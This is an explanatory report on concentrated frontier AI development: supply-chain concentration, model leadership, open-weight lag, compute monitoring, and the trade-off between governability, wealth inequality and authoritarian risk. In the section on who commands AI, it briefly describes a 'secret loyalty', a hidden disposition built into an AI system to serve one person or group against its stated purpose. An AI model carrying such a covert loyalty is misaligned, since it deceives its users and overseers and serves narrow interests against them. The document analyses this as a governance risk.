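# Concentrated AI Capability: Governability, Wealth Inequality and Authoritarian Risk

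## What is the claimed trade-off, and what does "concentrated" mean?

Only a small number of organisations build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, because few can pay for the specialised chips, electricity, data and expert staff needed to build them. An organisation that can train models at or near the best capability of the day is called a frontier developer. People in AI policy have long disputed whether the world should want few frontier developers or many, and much of the dispute is about a supposed trade-off. With only a few developers, regulators have fewer parties to watch and restrain. But those developers, or a government that commands them, may gather wealth and power that nobody can check.

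In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore look reasonable. But he objects that this leaves a handful of private companies to decide who may work at the frontier.

The trade-off bundles together three claims:

1. Fewer frontier developers are easier to govern.
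2. Fewer frontier developers make wealth more unequal.
3. Fewer frontier developers raise authoritarian risk, which is the chance that a person or small group uses AI to take power, or to hold it, free of elections, courts and public consent.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A country with a single developer could tax its profits heavily and share out the proceeds, in which case the second claim would fail there whether or not the first held. Ten rival developers could make their shareholders enormously rich without any of them coming close to political power. A lone developer might have so much more money and expertise than its regulator that a dozen smaller ones would have been easier to regulate. There is a trade-off only if the first claim and at least one of the other two are true. If the first is false, the main argument for keeping the number of developers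 small fails.

### Compute, weights and release

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model repeatedly makes predictions about its data, such as the next word of a text, and a computer measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. For the models behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

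Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model without paying to train it again. In a closed release, the file stays on machines the developer controls. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, refuse them or cut a customer off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The capability lag is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its appearing in models that many others can run.

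In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness. A developer can be more or less open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and the consequences differ for each.

### Who trains, who can use, who owns, who commands

Concentration is the degree to which few parties train, can use, own or command advanced AI. These four come apart quite easily.

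AI capability can be concentrated in training but widespread in use, as it would be if one developer trained every leading model and sold access to a billion people. Alex Chalmers draws much the same distinction, between production and deployment, in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He concedes that no arrangement for deployment can end a few laboratories' control over the most powerful models, but he thinks medical licensing bodies, insurers and procurement officers can still make those laboratories answer to many different institutions.

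The reverse is also possible. Five developers could reach the frontier while each keeps its best model for its own staff and a few approved clients, so that training is spread across five parties but use is narrow. Counting users can also mislead, because a person who depends on one provider is in a weak position however many other people use it. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), therefore calls for portability, so that users could take their accumulated context to another provider as they would take a phone number to another carrier.

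Neither of these determines how concentrated ownership is. Two fiercely competing developers might have the same investment funds as their main shareholders, and a single developer might belong to millions of savers through their pension funds. The owners who matter may also be elsewhere in the supply chain. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* lists chip suppliers and data-centre owners, along with model developers, among those who could accumulate power.

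Command is about whose orders a developer or model will follow. Twenty developers with different owners and customers are under one command if a head of state can direct them all by emergency decree. A founder with special voting shares can command a company while owning little of it. Command can also be invisible. An AI system may have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into it to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the think tank Forethought, distinguishes several of these effects of merging Western development: fewer rival projects, less access for everyone else, and closer ties to one government with one President.

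Each claim in the trade-off depends on a different kind of concentration. The governability claim is mostly about who trains the models, because a regulator would have to watch those parties. The wealth claim depends on ownership and on what users must pay. The claim about authoritarian risk depends above all on who commands the models, and then on whether anyone outside that command can use comparable ones. Showing that three or four companies train the leading models establishes a premise of the governability claim, but most of the case for the other two still has to be made.

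### Seeing and compelling

Governability is how well an outside authority can see what a developer does and make it comply. An authority can have either ability without the other. For example, any regulator can download and test an open-weight model, but no court order can recall the copies other people already have. If a secretive laboratory occupies a single campus in the regulator's jurisdiction, the police could quickly close it, but officials would have no reason to order this if they didn't know what the laboratory had built.

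Bostrom argued in 2017 that the effect of openness on the chance of a government takeover depends on what is made open. Openness about capabilities lets a government see when and where it would have to step in, which makes it more likely to nationalise the leading project. Openness about science and source code works against a takeover because it spreads development over more places, some of them abroad, and leaves less proprietary material to seize.

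Having fewer developers plausibly makes it easier for regulators to see what they are doing, because there are fewer sites to inspect. It is less obvious whether it makes developers easier to compel. Regulators have fewer companies to give orders to, but each is bigger and can spend more on lawyers, lobbyists and experts. Each may also be better able to achieve regulatory capture, which means bending a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the firms it regulates.

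A developer can be governable whether or not the authority over it deserves to be obeyed. A developer that a president can see into completely and direct at will is as governable as possible, but it is also the tool that a president bent on staying in office would want. The first and third claims can therefore have the same cause, so greater governability doesn't automatically mean greater safety.

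### Income and wealth

The second claim is about wealth, which people often confuse with income. Wealth is what a household owns at a given moment minus what it owes, while income is what it receives in a year from work, property and benefits.

Suppose ten households each earn $50,000 a year and have $100,000 in savings, and one of them also holds $1 million of shares in a frontier developer that pays no dividend. That household has 55% of the group's wealth. If the shares triple in price, its share rises to 77.5%, though all ten households still earn $50,000. If the developer instead pays a few engineers very large salaries and they spend everything they earn, income inequality rises but wealth inequality barely changes.

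Rent, in the economist's sense, is income above what was needed to bring a good or service to market, usually because competition is lacking. A developer without serious rivals can earn rent, and investors who expect the rent to last will bid up its shares, so shareholders can become wealthier years before the developer earns that income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital. If AI does work that firms used to pay people for, the labour share may fall even if many developers compete and none earns rent, and the cause would then be automation rather than concentration.

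### The case for few hands and the case for divided power

Bostrom's two papers contain much of the case for limiting dangerous capability to a few actors, though he is more hesitant in both than a simple statement of the trade-off suggests. When he wrote the first, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences, and OpenAI had recently been founded with openness in its name. People working on AI safety already disagreed about openness, as Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) recorded in *Clopen AI*.

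Bostrom separates the control problem of making AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of getting the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good. If everybody has the same algorithms, more developers reach the frontier at about the same time. Suppose the safety mechanism takes six months to add after the rest of the system works, or the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer with a long lead can accept that delay or slowdown, but one with close rivals may not be able to. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without the safeguard, and harder for all of them to agree on a pause.

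For the political problem, the same tight race makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits. But Bostrom does not think openness reliably prevents this. When computing power limits progress, equal access to algorithms favours whoever already has money and hardware. If only one insight is missing, openness lets a small group that finds it combine it with everyone else's work and pull ahead. He also distinguishes a small group capturing the future from what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the top, which could in principle represent everybody. A singleton might be easier to create with fewer actors. He thought a closer race probably made the political problem worse on balance, judged by existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects).

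Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the worry about AI to invention in general. He compares research to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His main example is a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and human motives vary enough that a few people would destroy everything even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's population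 dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

As a partial remedy in biology, he suggests that "a small number of closely monitored providers" could offer DNA synthesis as a service, in place of machines that anyone can buy. Closed AI release similarly gives users access to a service instead of the model itself. A general remedy would require both surveillance good enough to intercept anyone preparing mass destruction and global governance able to overrule states. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower imposing order on the rest would meet the governance requirement.

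Bostrom acknowledges that such tools could help despotic regimes put down rebellion and that a captured world government might never permit an alternative. He also warns that a surveillance system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if its builders never intend to activate it. He takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether the benefits of these tools outweigh the risks overall. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the popular story behind the hypothesis, that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. His doubt matters because, by Bostrom's own account, the case for stronger surveillance and global governance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true.

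The opposing tradition is much older. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* traces the American version to the French jurist Montesquieu, whose *Spirit of the Laws* came out in 1748. *Federalist 47* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays arguing for ratification of the United States constitution, defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands, "whether of one, a few or many". In No. 48 of *The Federalist Papers*, James Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson's complaint that all powers in Virginia ended up with the legislature. Jefferson took no comfort in the fact that "a plurality of hands" exercised them. The same objection applies to the case of the twenty developers and the emergency decree.

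Madison argues in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. Elections are the primary check, but he wanted further precautions, so he proposed giving each branch the means and the motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A federal system divides power twice, between two levels of government and then among the branches of each. Madison also considered protecting the weak through an authority independent of society, but he called this a precarious security because such an authority might side with the oppressors or turn on everyone. His objection also counts against giving a single guardian control of dangerous technology.

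Dean Ball, in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), applies this to AI. He argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that machines may remove that need. But he rejects the most radical decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions is not in balance either. Ball works at OpenAI, one of the companies whose position is in question, though he writes in his own name and says that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy.

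Adding independent parties makes harms that any one of them can cause more likely and harms that any one of them can block less likely, which explains part of the disagreement. In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom points out that when many actors can each take some step on their own, the chance that at least one takes it approaches one as their number grows. With n independent actors, each having probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that is about 5% for five actors and 63% for a hundred. This formula fits harms that one party can cause alone, such as publishing a dangerous model. Madison was worried about harms that any one party can block. If a seizure of power succeeds only when all of n independent checks fail, each with probability q, the chance is qⁿ. At q = 10%, that falls from one in ten with a single check to one in 100,000 with five. But this second result depends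 heavily on independence, which a common commander removes, so five developers that all obey one president count as a single check in this calculation.

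## How concentrated is advanced AI today, and which way is it moving?

The supply chain behind an AI model has six steps. Toolmakers build chipmaking machines, and foundries use them to make chips for chip designers. Data-centre owners install the chips, frontier developers train models on them, and application companies build products on the models. Concentration can differ greatly from one step to the next.

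### Chip-making equipment and chip manufacture

Chip-making equipment was a $136.2 billion market in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The largest supplier, the Dutch company ASML, took $27.5 billion of that, or about 20%. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA completed the top five, as they had in 2024. No toolmaker appears to dominate the whole market, but ASML is the world's only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on the most advanced chips.

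Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Five equal firms give 5 × 400 = 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring makes large firms count for more. If the two smallest of the four firms merge, the index rises to 3,400, though the leader's share hasn't changed. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same figure, which is about 3.3 for an index of 3,000. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

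The result depends on how one defines the market. The index for all chip-making equipment cannot be much above 2,000, since no equipment maker has more than about 20% of total sales, but for extreme ultraviolet machines alone it is 10,000.

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers the ten largest foundries, which makes it a good basis for calculating concentration. The leader is TSMC, a publicly traded Taiwanese company.

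| Foundry | Share of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 72.5 | 5,256 |
| Samsung | 5.9 | 35 |
| SMIC | 5.4 | 29 |
| UMC | 3.9 | 15 |
| GlobalFoundries | 3.2 | 10 |
| Next five, each squared separately | 5.5 together | 8 |
| Index | | about 5,350 |

(The shares of the last five come from dividing their revenues by the total that TSMC's share implies, about $55 billion. All the smaller foundries would add less than three points.)

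An index of 5,350 is equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized firms, and it has been rising. It was about 4,100 in the second quarter of 2024, based on the shares in The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*. A year later TSMC had 70.2%, according to Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025), which puts the index just above 5,000. The rise may be levelling off, as Counterpoint Research, which defines the market slightly differently, found TSMC's share unchanged at 73% over the first two quarters of 2026.

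These figures cover all contract chip-making, including cheap chips for displays and power supplies, so they probably understate the concentration in AI chips. There is some competition at the leading edge, though. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products with 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. It is unclear whether they can win large orders from AI chip designers, and TSMC's share had not yet fallen.

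### AI chips, data centres and applications

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of sales overstates its share of the computing that AI developers use. But competition between designers does little to spread out manufacturing. TrendForce says TSMC's advanced production lines are fully booked because of demand for both graphics processors for AI servers, Nvidia's main product, and the custom AI processors that compete with them.

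Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud businesses, which rent out data-centre computing, and all three also have stakes in frontier AI developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind outright and has a minority stake in Anthropic. Amazon also has a minority stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. These holdings make the three developers less independent of one another and of their suppliers than they appear, though a minority stake doesn't by itself let a cloud company give orders to a developer.

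Applications are the easiest step to enter, since a small company can rent a model or download one with open weights. But the frontier developers also sell popular applications, so a company that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier that may also be its competitor.

### Who has held the lead in frontier models

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide than market share to who has the most capable model. The research institute Epoch AI calculates it by combining results from over 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median for the 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a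 change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Counting only clear differences would make several of the leads moderately longer.

A new leading model often came from the developer that already led, so the seven-week figure makes competition look fiercer than it was. Going by release dates in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the lead passed from one developer to another nine times in that period, and OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set all the records. Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and a later Anthropic model was on top in November, according to a dashboard where Globaia republishes the scores. A rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked Anthropic first in September, followed by OpenAI, then Meta.

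Several other developers are close behind. In early August 2026 the record stood at 162.5 points, and eight developers had a model within nine points of it: the three record-setters, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so nine points is less than eight months of progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, higher than the best models from Google, Meta and xAI, though the margins of error overlap.

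Leading models are more concentrated by country. In a comparison by Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was near the low end of that range, scoring just below a model that OpenAI had released a little over four months earlier.

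### What pushes towards fewer developers

Training is a fixed cost that a developer pays once, however many people use the model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, a figure it labels speculative, and that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3 in 2024. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the larger run would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost roughly $700 million, while the smaller would cost under $5 million. These sums exclude staff, data, failed runs and preliminary experiments. A $700 million run costs $70 per user with ten million users and $7 with a hundred million, so the developer with the most users can charge less or spend more on its next model.

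Frontier developers or their partners must also build capacity long before it earns revenue. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would finish the larger run in about 145 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion, excluding buildings and power supply. Companies with large profits or patient investors can much more easily spend on that scale.

Money may not be enough to get chips when they are scarce. TSMC's most advanced lines are fully booked, so a newcomer has to wait for capacity or outbid companies that ordered earlier. Electricity is a similar constraint, because a new grid connection can take years.

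AI may also speed up the research of the company that makes it. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff can write code and run experiments faster than rivals, build a better model sooner and then use that one the same way. If a developer is six months ahead and its models make its research 20% faster than its nearest rival's, in a year it makes 14.4 months of progress at the rival's pace, and its lead grows to 8.4 months. The effect would compound if the speed advantage grew with the lead, but fade if rivals could soon buy equally good models or learn the same methods.

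The short leads that Epoch AI measured are evidence against a runaway effect, at least up to mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about unreleased models, because a company could get far ahead internally without affecting a public index.

### What pushes the other way

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen quickly. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025, scores about ten points higher than GPT-4 and took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirty-eighth as much.

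This helps developers catch up with older models more than it helps them challenge the leaders. Many can now match GPT-4 cheaply, but GPT-4 is no longer the frontier, and the leaders can use the same improvements to get more out of their much larger budgets. Still, a large budget doesn't guarantee the lead. Grok 4 never set a record on the index, while GPT-5 did a month later, using less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute by another speculative estimate.

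Part of the apparent saving may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of other models. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This avoids some of the cost of working out how to produce good answers, but someone still had to pay to train the stronger model. Distillation can help a developer close much of the gap with a stronger model, but it is far less useful for overtaking one. The stronger model's developer can try to detect and block customers who distill it.

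Open weights spread capability more directly, because a company can start from a finished model and adapt it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. But the few companies able to train such models can stop publishing them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered its new leading model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of its most capable ones closed, as Epoch AI's records show.

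### How far decentralised training has got

A more radical possibility is that people without a large data centre could pool their chips over the internet to train models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training, in which many contributors supply the hardware, ideally with no one in charge. They use "distributed training" for one company training across several of its own sites.

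Communication is the main technical obstacle to both. In ordinary training, chips work on different parts of the data and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full exchange moves 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The chips would sit idle most of the time. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites merge their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the delay averages about a third of a second per step. Some methods also compress what the sites send. Kryś and colleagues estimate that communication can be reduced by a factor of a thousand or more in total.

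In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread around the world. The model scores 100 on Epoch AI's index, where the record at its release was nearly 137. Meta's LLaMA-13B had reached about the same score as INTELLECT-1 21 months earlier. The method therefore worked, but the resulting model was far below the frontier. By mid-2025, Prime Intellect had also used the method for a later stage of training, in INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues still listed the performance and scalability of such models as open questions, and described the absence of a central coordinator as something "to be achieved".

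They expect the methods to let more people train models, though perhaps not at the frontier. The largest companies can use the same methods to join up their data centres and get around the power limits at any one site. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centres. Better long-distance training could therefore increase the number of developers while raising the scale needed to stay in the lead.

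### The lag of open-weight models

If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, frontier developers don't have exclusive use of a capability for long. To estimate this lag, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times using resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leading model if it beat that model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

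The average lag was four months. But the 5% test favors open-weight models, and the lag rises to six months if an open-weight model must have the higher score. The average difference in score was eight points (90% confidence interval of seven to 11), or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The six-month figure therefore seems a better guide to how far behind a user of open weights is.

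Even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so the index compares open-weight models with the best released models, which may trail the true frontier.

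The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a shorter lag, based on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. That comparison measures the lag on the day the open-weight model came out, when the lag is shortest, whereas Epoch AI's average also includes the weeks until the next open-weight release. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points above GLM-5.2 on the same index.

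The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The model did better on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, lagged by six to seven months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

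The general gap has widened slightly from the average lag of three months that an earlier Epoch AI study found, while the cyber gap has narrowed from the six to 10 months that AISI measured for earlier open-weight models. Neither change is large enough, given the methods, to establish a trend.

### Which kinds of concentration are high, and which are changing

Training of the most advanced AI is highly concentrated, and this has changed little since 2023. More developers compete just behind the three record-setters, and that will probably remain true as long as followers can reach last year's capability at a fraction of last year's cost.

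Use of an AI capability becomes less concentrated as the capability ages. For roughly the first half-year, people outside the leading companies can use a new capability only on those companies' terms, if at all. After that, they can increasingly run comparable models themselves. There is no good evidence that this lag is getting much shorter or longer, but it could lengthen without outsiders noticing if developers held back more of their best models.

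Ownership is most concentrated near the start of the supply chain, and that concentration is rising. The foundry index went up by almost a third in two years. TSMC and ASML also have more durable positions than the companies that train models. A frontier developer can lose its lead in weeks, while a challenger to TSMC or ASML would need years to build the factories or learn to make the machines.

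It is harder to measure how concentrated control over these developers is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer to different boards, but all three are American-owned, so the US government could in principle give orders to every developer that has set a record since 2023. The developers best placed to escape such an order are Chinese, and they answer to the Chinese government.

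## Why should a few developers be easier to govern than many?

People who think a few frontier developers would be easier to govern than many usually have four reasons: there would be fewer developers that might fail badly, fewer large collections of chips to watch, less pressure to neglect safety in a race, and fewer places from which a thief could steal a model. Strictly, only the point about chips concerns governability, since the others are mostly reasons why a regulator would have less to prevent.

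### Counting failures

Suppose each of N developers has an independent chance p of a serious failure in a given year. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, as it is for any harm that one party can cause alone. If p is 2%, that chance is 9.6% for five developers and about 64% for fifty.

The difference is even bigger when the regulator has a fixed staff. If its inspectors can prevent nine in ten failures among five developers, each developer's chance of failure falls to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one failure falls to 1%. The same inspectors, spread over fifty developers, might prevent only half the failures, leaving about a 40% chance of at least one.

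Failures of this kind can happen even when every developer is careful and well-intentioned. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want the common good and differ only in judgement. Each agent estimates the value of some step, such as publishing a hazardous discovery, with a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent. Among frontier developers, the step could be publishing the weights of a model that every other developer would have kept closed.

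The same problem arises when any one party can block a decision, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. Any developer could likewise block a voluntary pause in AI development by refusing to join. If each developer independently had a 90% chance of joining, all of them would join 59% of the time if there were five developers, but only 0.5% of the time if there were fifty.

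Agents can deal with the unilateralist's curse without reducing their number. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they could pool their evidence, obey existing laws, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. Agents who cannot communicate can still demand a margin for error. In one version of the model, two agents do best if each acts only when it estimates the action's value at above 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. Fifty developers under a binding rule about releases could therefore be safer than five who each decide alone.

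Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, even though most people with the same access presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in defence of unilateral action.

Another version of the argument adapts Bostrom's urn of inventions. Each new project to build very advanced AI is a draw from an urn of possible systems, some of which will do what their designers intend and some of which won't. If a single bad draw could be catastrophic, the world should make as few draws as possible. But the number of draws depends on how many models are trained, and a few developers can train many. Three developers built all 17 models that led Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026. The argument also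 assumes that good systems could not restrain a bad one. If they could, extra draws might help.

The counting formula itself has several weaknesses. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Imagine that a shared training method turns out to be dangerous in one year out of ten, and that each developer then has a 20% chance of failing, but no chance in other years. The average is still 2% a year. Yet the chance of at least one failure is now 6.7% for five developers and 10% for fifty, far below the 64% that independence implied. (The fifty would have a worse time in the bad year, when ten of them would fail on average.)

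The value of p may also depend on N. Under the formula, five developers that each have a 2% chance of failure have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure between them, so merging them would reduce the risk only if the new developer's chance of failure was below 9.6%. The formula can't be used to predict whether it would be, because the new developer might be more careful, since it had no rivals and could afford more safety staff, or less careful, since no comparable developer was checking its work.

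The formula also leaves out how much harm a failure does. If fifty small developers each have a 2% annual chance of causing a $1 billion accident, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. One large developer with a 2% annual chance of causing a $100 billion accident would have far fewer accidents, but the expected loss would be $2 billion a year.

### Seeing, counting and withholding chips

A regulator has to find the developers before it can inspect them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is the best input to track, for four reasons:

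- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and use their speed to work out how large a model a cluster could train.
- **Supply chain concentration.** Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them.

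Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Smaller computing clusters are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure cluster size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A facility with 10,000 of them uses about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 can often use more ordinary air-cooled units. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

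Electricity records also become less useful as computing clusters get smaller. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but a 100-kilowatt load could belong to any of millions of commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much harder below that. This limit comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

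It also assumes that nobody is hiding the cluster. Power lines to a large facility are visible from space, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors could visit any site with abnormally high electricity use. But a government might avoid using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner, but only 15% are in facilities that Epoch AI has located. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities, so a more thorough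 search would locate more of the chips.

How much these limits matter depends on what a small cluster can do. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would match GPT-4's training compute in about two months but would take four years to match Grok 4's. A thousand chips, which a satellite might well miss, could train a model like gpt-oss-20b, which scores higher than GPT-4, in 16 days. Watching large clusters can therefore identify who is at the frontier, but not everyone who has reached the frontier of a few years ago. Sastry and colleagues expect that, as long as scaling remains worthwhile, the compute needed for any fixed capability will keep falling and the compute needed for the best model will keep rising.

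Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster for training. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. They worry that similarly small models trained on biological data could help people design weapons.

Large clusters are hard to hide, so it is unclear how much the number of developers matters. If a million chips are shared equally, ten developers have 100,000 each, which are difficult to hide, while a thousand developers have 1,000 each, which are easy to hide. Visibility is therefore a good reason to prefer ten developers to a thousand, but a weak reason to prefer one to ten.

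Concentration in chipmaking could also give a regulator much of the same benefit, however many developers there are. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could track new chips from the factory even if they had to control small clusters, because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Baker and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if developers split their work across small clusters.

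Compute used after training is a further difficulty. Running a trained model is called inference, and a model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute on each one, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much training compute. By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with more than 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A law that applies above a threshold of training compute could miss it. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many data centres, so it would be harder to tell from the largest sites who had the most capable AI.

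Ord notes that many methods stop improving results beyond a certain amount of inference. He was writing after reports that larger training runs had brought only modest gains, but developers have kept enlarging them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Large runs are therefore still a useful sign of who is near the frontier, though a less complete one than before.

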